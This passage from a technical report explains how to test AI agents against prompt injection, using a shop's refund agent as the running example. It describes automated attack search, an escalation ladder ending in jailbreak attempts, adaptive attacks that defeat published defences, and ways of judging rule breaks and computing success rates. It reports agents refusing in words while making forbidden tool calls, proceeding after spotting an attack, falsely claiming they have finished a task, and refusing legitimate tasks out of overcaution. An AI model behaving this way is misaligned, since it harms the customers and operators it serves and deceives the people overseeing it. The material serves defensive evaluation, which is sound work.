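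The difficulty of a fixed set also depends on which models were attacked to build it. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their contest. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look perfectly safe.

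### Human testers

Public competitions recruit attackers with prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in 2025 that offered $171,800 and drew almost 2,000 participants. It rewarded the number of breaks, speed and the first break of each kind, and it added new scenarios every week. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants could raise their scores by shortening attacks that already worked.

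Organisers also have to keep the models' reputations from influencing the attackers. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each of the 464 participants saw the models under random false names, and the default model was effectively random too. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and asked automated judges for a verdict when they thought it had worked. In the 2025 contest, participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government AI institutes.

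Human testers often know more than real attackers. Participants in the Arena saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Testers' skill also varies widely, and a few experts produced a large share of the successes, so an average over all attempts combines the results of experts and beginners.

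Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, one broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The collective result somewhat overstates people's advantage, because many participants worked on each scenario and the search ran only once.

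A prize contest makes sense for a model developer, or for a company whose agent could do great damage. The shop can get part of the benefit by giving a few experienced testers the refund policy, a staging copy and a day or two. Nasr and colleagues also advise the designers of a defence to try to break it by hand, since they are often best placed to know its weaknesses.

### Automated search

An automated search repeats four steps:

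1. Propose: a language model writes candidate attacks from a description of the goal and a selection of earlier attempts.
2. Run: the program puts each candidate into the test environment and runs the agent.
3. Score: a check or a second model rates how close the agent came to the forbidden outcome.
4. Revise: the program keeps the promising candidates and returns them, with their scores, to the model that writes the attacks.

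In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model wrote eight candidates at a time, and a critic model rated each from 1 to 10 and added comments. While every attempt was failing, a pass-or-fail result would not have shown which ones to build on. The program also stored the best attacks of different lengths and kinds separately, so that one successful style did not crowd out the rest.

Reinforcement learning is an alternative that needs more resources. It changes the attacking model itself, making it more likely to write the kinds of attack that scored well. The trained attacker can produce thousands of attacks across many tasks, but it may learn to exploit the score. One of Nasr's attackers raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, and a tester at the shop should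 do the same.

### Testing a deployed agent by conversation

AI-Infra-Guard, the open-source tool that Yang and colleagues built for testing live agents through conversation, works as follows.

1. An attacking model first talks to the agent to find out what it can do.
2. Four workers then run in parallel. They look for data leaks, misuse of tools, obedience to injected instructions, and authorisation bypass, which means obtaining another user's data or a privileged action. If the agent lacks the capability that an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe and stops.
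3. Each worker climbs an escalation ladder. It begins with a direct, harmless-looking request. If the agent refuses, the worker tries role play, encoded text or claims to override the agent's instructions, and it turns to open jailbreak attempts only after further refusals.
4. When a worker has confirmed one weakness of a given type, a stop rule ends the search for that type.
5. Where possible, a planted token confirms the result. For example, the tester puts a canary on a web page and the worker tries to make the agent fetch that page. The attempt counts only if the canary appears in the agent's reply.
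6. The final report gives the exchange that proves each weakness, and the total number of exchanges as a measure of cost.

With the refund agent, the survey would find tools for order lookup, refunds, tickets and email but none for running code, so attempts to run commands would end after one probe. The authorisation worker would ask for other customers' orders and, if refused, might claim to be in an administrator mode.

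The procedure suits a quick search for faults on a metered service, but it does not produce a meaningful success rate because the workers stop at the first success. The web-page canary proves that the agent fetched a page, which is a break only if a rule forbids it. The injection worker pastes its supposed document into the chat, but a real attack in a delivery note would arrive through a tool, and agents can respond differently to text from these two sources. The tester also has to check the ledger, because the worker receives only the agent's replies.

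Yang and colleagues rate the evidence for authorisation bypass as the weakest of any family, because the judge needs context to know whose data the agent has revealed. Canary addresses in the shop's test accounts remove most of this doubt.

### SkillAttack: revising an attack after each failure

AI-Infra-Guard can also examine a skill's files. *SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses that function as the first stage of a search that tests whether someone who can only type messages to an agent can exploit a skill without altering it.

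In the first stage, a model reads the skill's instructions and code and lists up to five possible weaknesses. For each one, it records what the attacker controls, which sensitive operation the attacker could reach and under what conditions. In the second stage, the attacking model works out a path for each weakness. For the shop's returns skill, the path might start with a customer's message, pass through the instructions for making a label to a script that reads a file, and end with the customer receiving a private file. The model then writes an innocent-looking message meant to lead the agent along this path.

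The third stage runs the message and examines what the agent did. If the attack failed, the program identifies where the agent left the intended path and why, for example because it refused or cleaned up the input. The program then revises the path first and the message second, for up to five rounds.

Duan and colleagues tested 171 skills with ten models in the OpenClaw framework. Seventy-one came from an existing benchmark of skills with harmful instructions, which were openly malicious in 30 skills and ambiguous in 41. The other 100 were the most popular skills on a public marketplace. The table gives the share of skills for which at least one attack succeeded, with models ordered from most to least resistant.

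| Skills | One openly malicious request | Benchmark's own attack | SkillAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with openly malicious instructions | 3–13% | 13–43% | 73–93% |
| 41 with ambiguous instructions | 0–12% | 5–20% | 56–88% |
| 100 popular skills | 1–4% | not applicable | 9–26% |

The last row matters most to the shop because its returns skill is presumably not malicious. With GPT-5.4, the rate for popular skills was 2% under a single malicious request and 23% under SkillAttack.

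Some of this difference comes from the number of attempts. SkillAttack could pursue five weaknesses for five rounds each, while the simple attack got one message per skill. The judge, a language model, also counted attempts at a harmful operation as successes. Still, the timing of the successes suggests that revision helped. About 65% of the successful attacks first worked in rounds three or four. Only about 24% first worked in rounds one or two, so a tester who stopped there would have missed most of the exploitable skills.

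### Good scores on fixed sets, and what happened to them

SkillAttack is an adaptive attack because it changes in response to what the agent does. Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table shows some of the results for two older models on 80 AgentDojo cases. The first figure is for one of AgentDojo's fixed attack texts, and the second is for the automated search.

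| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting: mark parts of the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Sandwiching: repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard: an injection filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON: run the agent again without the user's request and compare its tool calls | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

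In the GPT-5 Mini column, the fixed text never worked, even with no defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded often enough to show that Spotlighting and PIGuard each lowered its success rate considerably. The two figures in a cell are not strictly comparable because the search had up to 800 queries per case and the fixed text had one attempt.

Defences trained on fixed attacks failed for a similar reason. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a 2% success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, while attacks found by the search had a 96% success rate. Filters missed many of the new attacks because the injected text looked like ordinary notes about procedure. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases.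 Such defences suit fewer tasks, but they may suit a refund agent with a few set procedures.

Later work on newer systems supports the same conclusion. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and reported a success rate above 85% for adaptive attacks against leading defences. *IterInject* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on nine targets. Attacks revised using feedback fully succeeded on five targets, compared with one for attacks written in a single attempt. Nine targets are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result shows that these attacks can succeed against a commercial product with several layers of protection.

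*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from agents trained to resist injection. When Qwen3.6-27B had an earlier kind of protective training, fixed attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded on 30% of 40 selected cases. With the paper's own training, fixed attacks still succeeded 0.5% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded on only 5% of the cases. An adaptive attack therefore does not always defeat a defence. However, the search used a small attacking model and about 250 attempts per case, and He and colleagues accept that a larger budget might succeed more often.

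### Does the shop face an unlimited attacker?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, regardless of effort. A defender can fairly reply that many deployments face weaker attackers. The shop's attacker is a customer with ten conversations and one real order, and the shop may notice the attack long before the eight-hundredth attempt.

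Attacks found on the open web partly support this reply. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint of hidden instructions on ordinary web pages. Whoever writes such a page usually doesn't know which agent will read it and may never learn why an attempt failed, so the attack resembles an entry in a fixed set. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani says that the impact grows with the agent's privileges, and that a browser agent that can only summarise is low-risk. The refund agent is a greater risk because it can send money.

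However, adapting an attack is getting easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. An attacker also doesn't need to develop the whole attack on the target. A customer could practise on another agent built on the same model, or copy a method that someone else has posted online.

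The shop should therefore test with two budgets, one that matches the attacker it described when setting up the test and a much larger one that shows how quickly the protection fails against a more determined attacker. A low rate on the first budget is useful evidence about ordinary dishonest customers, but the shop shouldn't present it as evidence about all attackers.

### When thousands of attacks are really a few

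A search that finds many successful attacks may have found the same one many times. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a November report on the PIPETTE paper, Zorz (2026) wrote that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

He and colleagues used two existing attack tools based on reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen, and took the worst result for each copy. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

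"Easier to hijack" here means easier than the copy trained on the smaller collection, not necessarily easier than the model was before training. The evidence for the general pattern is also weak. In the other three comparisons, which used a second model or a different training method, the two copies differed by only one or two cases out of 40, and in one comparison the copy trained on the larger collection did better.

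The proposed explanation is still plausible. Once an attack tool finds a method that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by reusing it everywhere. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Training an agent on such a collection exposes it to thousands of versions of a few methods and may teach it little about the others.

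To measure how varied the attack methods were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced these descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They scored how fully the strategies found so far explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

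Their own tool adds a reward for new methods:

reward for novelty = success × (1 − share explained by known strategies)

Success is recorded as 1 or 0. A successful attack scores 0.1 if known strategies explain 90% of it and 0.8 if they explain 20%, while a failed attack scores 0 however unusual it is. The tool's score for outside attacks reached about 0.60, and training on its collection gave the lowest worst-case hijacking rate in all four comparisons. He and colleagues don't claim to have proven that low variety is the only cause, because the collections also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement.

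Human contests produce duplicates as well. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, but the remaining successful attacks included 63 nearly identical ones from one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These 63 breaks show that the template is widely useful, but they reveal only one method. The tester at the shop should therefore sort successful attacks by mechanism and by where the attacker wrote them, and direct further effort to combinations with few attempts.

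Some rewording is still useful. About 9% of the winning attacks in Lambda's contest had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. A refund agent that refuses one forged approval may accept a reworded one, so a tester needs to try several phrasings of each method before concluding that the agent resists it.

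## Deciding whether the agent broke a rule

After an attack, the tester must decide from the log whether the agent broke a rule. This is often easy with the refund agent, because the ledger shows whether it made a 450-dollar payment. Other runs are less clear, and testers who classify them differently can report very different attack success rates for the same agent.

### The four parts of a break

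A run is a break if four things are true:

1. A rule was in force when the agent acted.
2. An attack had reached the agent by then.
3. The agent did what the rule forbids, or disclosed what it protects.
4. The log matches a success condition that the tester fixed before the run.

The operator decides whether a rule is in force. Suppose a conversation grows so long that the framework shortens the prompt and removes the text stating the refund limit. The shop's rule still applies, so a 450-dollar payment breaks it, but the tester should note that the model no longer had the rule in its context.

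An attack reaches the agent when the attack's text enters the context, so a forged delivery note has no effect until the agent looks up the order. If the agent pays 450 dollars before reading the note, the note did not cause the payment.

Whether an agent broke a rule depends on the rule's exact wording. If a shop forbids disclosing one customer's data to another, an agent that opens customer B's record while talking to customer A has not broken the rule until it shares B's data with A. To forbid needless lookups as well, the shop has to write another rule.

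Defining a break before the test stops testers from counting a run as one just because it looks suspicious. Testers will still notice harms that nobody expected, such as the agent telling a customer how managers word their approvals. They should report these harms and write scenarios for them in the next test, but leave them out of the current test's break rate.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent tells the customer that a $450 refund is on the way but never calls the refund tool. No money has moved, so the agent has not broken the refund limit. But the customer has a written promise, which could cost the shop as much as a payment. A shop that worries about this needs a separate rule about promises, with its own success condition.

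An agent can also refuse a request in its reply but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, attacked six models that had tools for regulated work such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify that each action was authorised, they made a forbidden call and refused in the final reply in 219 of about 4,500 attacked runs. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. These runs count as rule breaks if the call went through, even though the reply was a refusal. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open models also made the call first and refused afterwards.

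A refusal in ordinary chat is even weaker evidence that an agent will avoid unsafe tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching harmful requests, with and without tools. With tools, the models made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

Studies disagree about whether a call stopped by a permission check counts as a broken rule. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that were carried out, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira count the attempt. Both numbers are useful, because in Cartagena and Teixeira's results, blocking forbidden calls made no detectable difference to how often models attempted them, but under the neutral prompt it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. If the payment system rejects the refund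 agent's 450-dollar request, the tester should record a blocked attempt and reserve "break" for runs in which the refund goes through. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a finer scale that separates refusals, failed calls, partly completed actions and fully completed ones.

Testers need to decide in advance whether a partial leak counts as breaking the rule. If the agent tells customer A that customer B lives on Quillhaven Row but omits the house number, a search for the full address finds nothing. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises AgentDojo for being this strict. When the attacker wants all of a user's unread emails, AgentDojo records a success only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one. The shop could treat the name, street, house number and phone number as separate secrets and decide which leaks count as breaking the rule. The agent might disguise a secret by encoding it, so the detector in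 the LessWrong post *your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you* also looks for canaries that are reversed, broken up by separators or written in common encodings such as base64.

Sometimes an agent breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose. Suppose a customer has two tickets about the same broken machine, a manager approves 450 dollars on one, and the agent pays against the other. The customer receives the right sum once, with a manager's consent, but the check records a violation because the ticket the agent used has no approval. The tester should keep the verdict, flag the run and ask the shop whether the condition is wrong. If the shop says it is, the tester has to correct it and rescore every run, including those that had counted in the agent's favour.

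An agent that refuses a forbidden payment in its second reply but makes it in its ninth has broken the rule. Tests that stop at the first refusal miss such violations and can also mislead a buyer choosing between models. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), found that closed models ranked differently when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

A warning doesn't cancel a rule break either. Cartagena and Teixeira found that in 222 of 254 failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the attack in its written reasoning before going ahead. They sorted the runs by keyword, so the count is approximate. In one run, the model described the request as a jailbreak, concluded that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four production passwords and keys. A warning from the refund agent would matter if the agent then waited for a manager to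 reply, but if it warns and pays in the same step, nobody has time to stop the payment.

A forbidden act with no attack present is not a break, and the tester should count it separately. In Cartagena and Teixeira's 3,887 runs with legitimate requests, the checks for forbidden actions fired 147 times, or 3.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these. In one case, the user asked only for a logging setting, but the model retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration.

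### Outcomes other than a break

A run in which the agent breaks no rule can end in several ways, and only some of them show that the agent defended itself. The table applies the outcome labels from AgentTrap (Zhuang et al.) to the forged delivery note.

| Outcome | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent read the note and paid 450 dollars without approval |
| Refused after reaching the attack | The agent read the note and declined to pay, or asked a manager |
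| Attack not triggered | The agent never looked up the order, so the note did not enter its context |
| No evidence | The agent read the note but neither paid nor refused, perhaps because it asked for a photo of the damage and the run ended |
| Inconclusive | Part of the log is missing, or a tool crashed |

Suppose 100 runs produce 12 successes, 20 refusals, 35 attacks not triggered, 25 runs with no evidence and 8 inconclusive runs. A tester who counts everything except success as a defence will report that the agent resisted 88% of attacks, although the log shows only 20 refusals. The agent read the note in 57 complete runs (the successes, the refusals and the runs with no evidence), and it paid in 12 of them, or 21%.

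The difference can be just as large in real tests. In AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini with a minimal set of tools avoided 48 of 91 attacks without explicitly blocking any. Cartagena and Teixeira found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of attacked runs under a neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude called no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models. Avoiding tools keeps data safe, but it also prevents a refund agent from doing its job.

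Inconclusive runs should be fixed and rerun where possible. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) uses a second model to diagnose runs that fail before reaching the behaviour under test, fix the setup and retry a limited number of times. Runs that still lack evidence get the verdict "uncertain". *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* leaves unresolved runs out of its violation rate and separately tracks how many runs received a verdict. The separate count matters because a fault may affect one agent more than another.

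### Programs, canaries, models and people as judges

A program that checks the ledger and the tool log gives the same verdict every time, and the agent cannot change that verdict with a persuasive reply. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replays each change the agent made on a copy of the starting data and ignores the agent's account of its work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) also checks what the recipient of stolen data actually received, and keeps its checks outside the agent's workspace. For the refund agent, a program can establish that 450 dollars left the shop without an approved ticket, but it is much less suited to deciding whether a sentence amounts to a promise.

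Fixed checks can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic and expert verdicts on web agents' runs. The benchmarks' rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful, partly because they rejected runs over trivial differences. The study covered task completion, but an equally strict check for rule-breaking under attack would miss some violations.

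Canary matches work well for detecting disclosures, and they can show how far an attack got. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked a secret token through four stages (exposed, persisted, relayed and executed) in 764 runs. But a match does not show whether the disclosure was allowed. Customer B's address is harmless in an email to customer B, so the check must cover the recipient as well as the text.

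A model judge can interpret a whole transcript, which makes it useful for detecting promises and paraphrased leaks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested such judges on a simulated refund desk very similar to the shop's. A script handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted one fault into a copy of the run, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This produced 300 runs known to be faulty and 100 known to be correct.

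A judge built on Qwen2.5 14B, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. For four of the six types of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. These faults had not changed the reply, so the judge could not have detected them. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms. However, it caught only 9 of 50 promises that the program had added to replies. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all the correct runs. Both models are old and the faults were artificial, but the method is worth copying. A tester can run a judge on matched pairs of good and bad runs from the refund agent before trusting its verdicts.

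### How often model judges are wrong

Three studies measured errors on larger collections. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent transcripts, about half of them unsafe, and people checked the labels. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 transcripts from four collections. JEV is a model that returns scores instead of written explanations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 855 responses from agents with memory.

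| Study | Judge | Unsafe cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATBench* | GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 68.5% |
| *ATBench* | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| Wang and Gao | GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 91.9% |
| Wang and Gao | JEV | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 99% | 61% |

The errors include both false alarms and missed violations. Judging from its figures, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 200 of ATBench's 503 safe transcripts, so it would make a fairly secure agent look dangerous. GLM-5.2 rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a third of the unsafe cases on average, and more than two thirds in the collection about credentials and other data moving between connected tools. Specialised safety filters can miss far more. Llama Guard 3 caught only 3.8% of ATBench's unsafe transcripts.

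Some judges also fail to return a verdict. In Wang and Gao's comparison of five judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 92.1%, but gave a usable answer on only 58.8% of transcripts.

Judges can mistake an agent's confidence for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge scored at most 0.537, even with a checklist, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o is an old model, but the refund agent might still mislead a judge by ending a conversation with a firm but false statement that it followed the refund policy.

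The judge is more accurate when it answers a narrow question. In one validation set from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 99.3% of individual criteria and 91.7% of whole transcripts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) narrows the task further. A program extracts one field, such as the emails to a particular recipient, and the judge answers one yes-or-no question about it three times. The majority answer is used. For the promise rule, the shop could extract the agent's replies and ask the judge whether any of them commits the shop to paying more than 100 dollars.

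The judge also needs a grading category that covers the rule. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose built-in judge graded conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a batch of 100 conversations, the system's pass-or-fail gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, but it had no category for these faults, and 113 of those conversations received their bad grade under "brand voice". The gate ignored the judge's grades and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or tripped a fixed check.

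People can interpret unclear rules and notice harms that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and they disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same safety verdict on 80% of 160 transcripts. A GPT-5.4 judge matched 85.2% of the verdicts on which the reviewers agreed. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeling errors in agent transcripts agreed 86.8% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. If reviewers disagree about the refund agent, the shop's rule may be ambiguous, in which case the shop should clarify it.

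A sensible procedure uses fixed checks wherever they apply, a model judge for questions of meaning, and people for disputed runs and a random sample of the rest. The tester can use the sample to estimate the judge's error rate and correct the attack success rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate on one agent does not generally carry over to another, so the sample has to come from the agent under test. *ASPI* (2026) follows a similar order with two model judges. When the judges disagree, it counts a success only if there is concrete evidence that the agent carried out at least part of the attacker's goal, which probably makes its rates slightly low.

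### Scoring ordinary work and needless refusals

An agent that refuses every request never breaks a rule, so the tester also has to score the agent on legitimate tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses AgentDojo's three measures: benign utility (the share of user tasks solved without an attack), utility under attack, and attack success rate. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a fixed attack.

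| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| A model that removes suspicious text from tool outputs | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The detector greatly reduced attack success, but it also halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Ma and colleagues found a similar loss with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without any defence, fixed attacks succeeded in less than 10% of cases. The PIGuard filter reduced this to zero but cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and rewritten attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. A shop with few attackers and many honest customers would probably lose more from this filter than it gained.

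Utility does not show why a task failed. The refund agent can fail by refusing to pay 450 dollars that a manager has approved or by paying the wrong customer, but only the first is a needless refusal. The needless refusal rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent refuses. These tasks should be close to the limits of the rules, because even an overcautious agent will answer a question about opening hours.

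Training an agent to refuse harmful requests can also make it less likely to use tools for harmless ones. *Before Retrieval Begins* trained several small models to refuse harmful requests and measured whether they still called a search tool. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer calls on harmful requests, but used the tool on only 80.7% of harmless ones. Two other models stopped using the tool for harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues strengthened an internal signal associated with refusal, but this nearly eliminated unsafe calls only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or damaged the output.

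An agent can complete the user's task and still break a rule, so *Beyond Instruction Override* scores the task and the attack separately. If the refund agent finishes the customer's task in 80 of 100 attacked runs and breaks a rule in 20, the number of runs in which it finished the task without breaking a rule could be anywhere from 60 to 80. The tester should therefore report the actual number of these runs too.

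### The model's failure or the system's

When the refund agent pays 450 dollars because of a forged note, the shop may blame the model, and the model's developer may point out that the shop's payment system allowed the payment. How a tester defines a broken rule depends partly on which of them is right.

In *the backbone breaker benchmark*, the security company Lakera argues for testing the model's decision on its own, because security fails at the moment a model makes a vulnerable decision. Its tests therefore isolate that moment. This makes models easier to compare and gives developers a specific failure to fix. It also prevents a strict permission check from hiding that a model is easy to fool.

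One argument for judging the whole system is that a leaked address harms the customer whichever component failed. The operator can also often prevent the leak without changing the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models in 580 scenarios on commercial and open agent frameworks. Controls that intervened as the agent acted worked substantially better than defences written into the prompt, and they preserved correct behaviour.

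The model's decision is also hard to separate from the operator's choices. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's attacked runs without a forbidden call ranged from 16% to 73%, so each figure reflects the prompt as well as the model.

The shop should therefore count a rule as broken only when the deployment as a whole fails to stop the forbidden action, and report blocked attempts alongside the breaks. If the agent often requests forbidden refunds but the payment system blocks them all, the payment system is enforcing the refund limit. The email tool doesn't check whose address the agent puts in a message, so a model that attackers can fool this easily may still leak customer data.

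## Turning runs into a rate

After judging, the tester has a verdict on each run. The tester can turn these verdicts into an attack success rate in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same runs.

### The main measures

Suppose the shop's tester runs 20 scenarios ten times each and finds six breaks in the 200 attempts. The table gives four measures for a concentrated version of this result, with three breaks in each of two scenarios, and a spread version, with one break in each of six scenarios. M is the number of attempts at a scenario, b is the number of breaks among them, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from M.

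| Measure | Formula | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | all breaks ÷ all attempts | 3% | 3% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one break | scenarios with b > 0 ÷ all scenarios | 10% | 30% |
| Success within k attempts (here k = 5) | average over scenarios of 1 − C(M − b, k) ÷ C(M, k) | 9.2% | 15% |
| Attempts to first break | (M + 1) ÷ (b + 1), median over scenarios with b > 0 | 2.75 | 5.5 |

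The last two formulas appear in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated jailbreak attempts. The third measure is the chance that five attempts, picked at random from the ten on record, include at least one break. For a scenario with three breaks, C(7, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 21 ÷ 252, so 8.3% of possible picks contain no break and 91.7% contain at least one. The average over all 20 scenarios, 18 of which had no breaks, is 9.2%. The fourth measure leaves out scenarios with no breaks, so the tester should report how many there were. Otherwise the concentrated result looks worse than the spread one, even though the agent kept its rules in 18 scenarios instead of 14.

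In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes. That is a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). In the earlier contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, about 3% of attempts likewise succeeded, but attackers broke every targeted policy.

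The right measure depends on what the shop wants to know. Success per attempt helps predict losses from many customers who each try once. Success within ten attempts is more useful for assessing the attacker described earlier, a customer with ten conversations. The share of scenarios in which the agent broke a rule shows how many weaknesses the shop has to fix.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, then:

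success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 3% chance of making the agent break a rule, the chance of at least one break is about 26% within ten attempts (1 − 0.97^10) and about 95% within 100. The first break takes about 33 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.03).

Now suppose that, for a second agent, two of the 20 scenarios break 30% of the time and the other 18 never do. The average is still 3% per attempt. Ten attempts at every scenario would break 9.7% of the scenarios on average, and 100 attempts would break 10%, which is the maximum. The shop could fix this agent's two weaknesses, but with the first agent it would have to limit how often anyone can try.

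Real data usually fall between these two patterns, and in the available results for agents, successes are strongly concentrated in some scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the Arena, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the gap could be due to attackers trying some scenarios more often than others. CRAFT, the attacker in the airline test, ran exactly four times per scenario and succeeded in 70% of attempts. With equal chances, it would have broken 99% of the scenarios at least once, but it broke 85%. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks several times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. With equal, independent chances, two attempts would already have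 given 82%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this unevenness in chat models, not agents, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. They modelled the chance of success as varying between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve fitted acceptably in nine of 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge.

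The number of attempts determined which of two attacks was stronger. One attack used a trained model to write suffixes for the requests, and the other randomly altered letters and capitals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply that the suffixes worked about 27% of the time on a single attempt and the random alterations about 15%. The random alterations overtook the suffixes at 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. The suffixes fell behind because they almost never worked on some requests.

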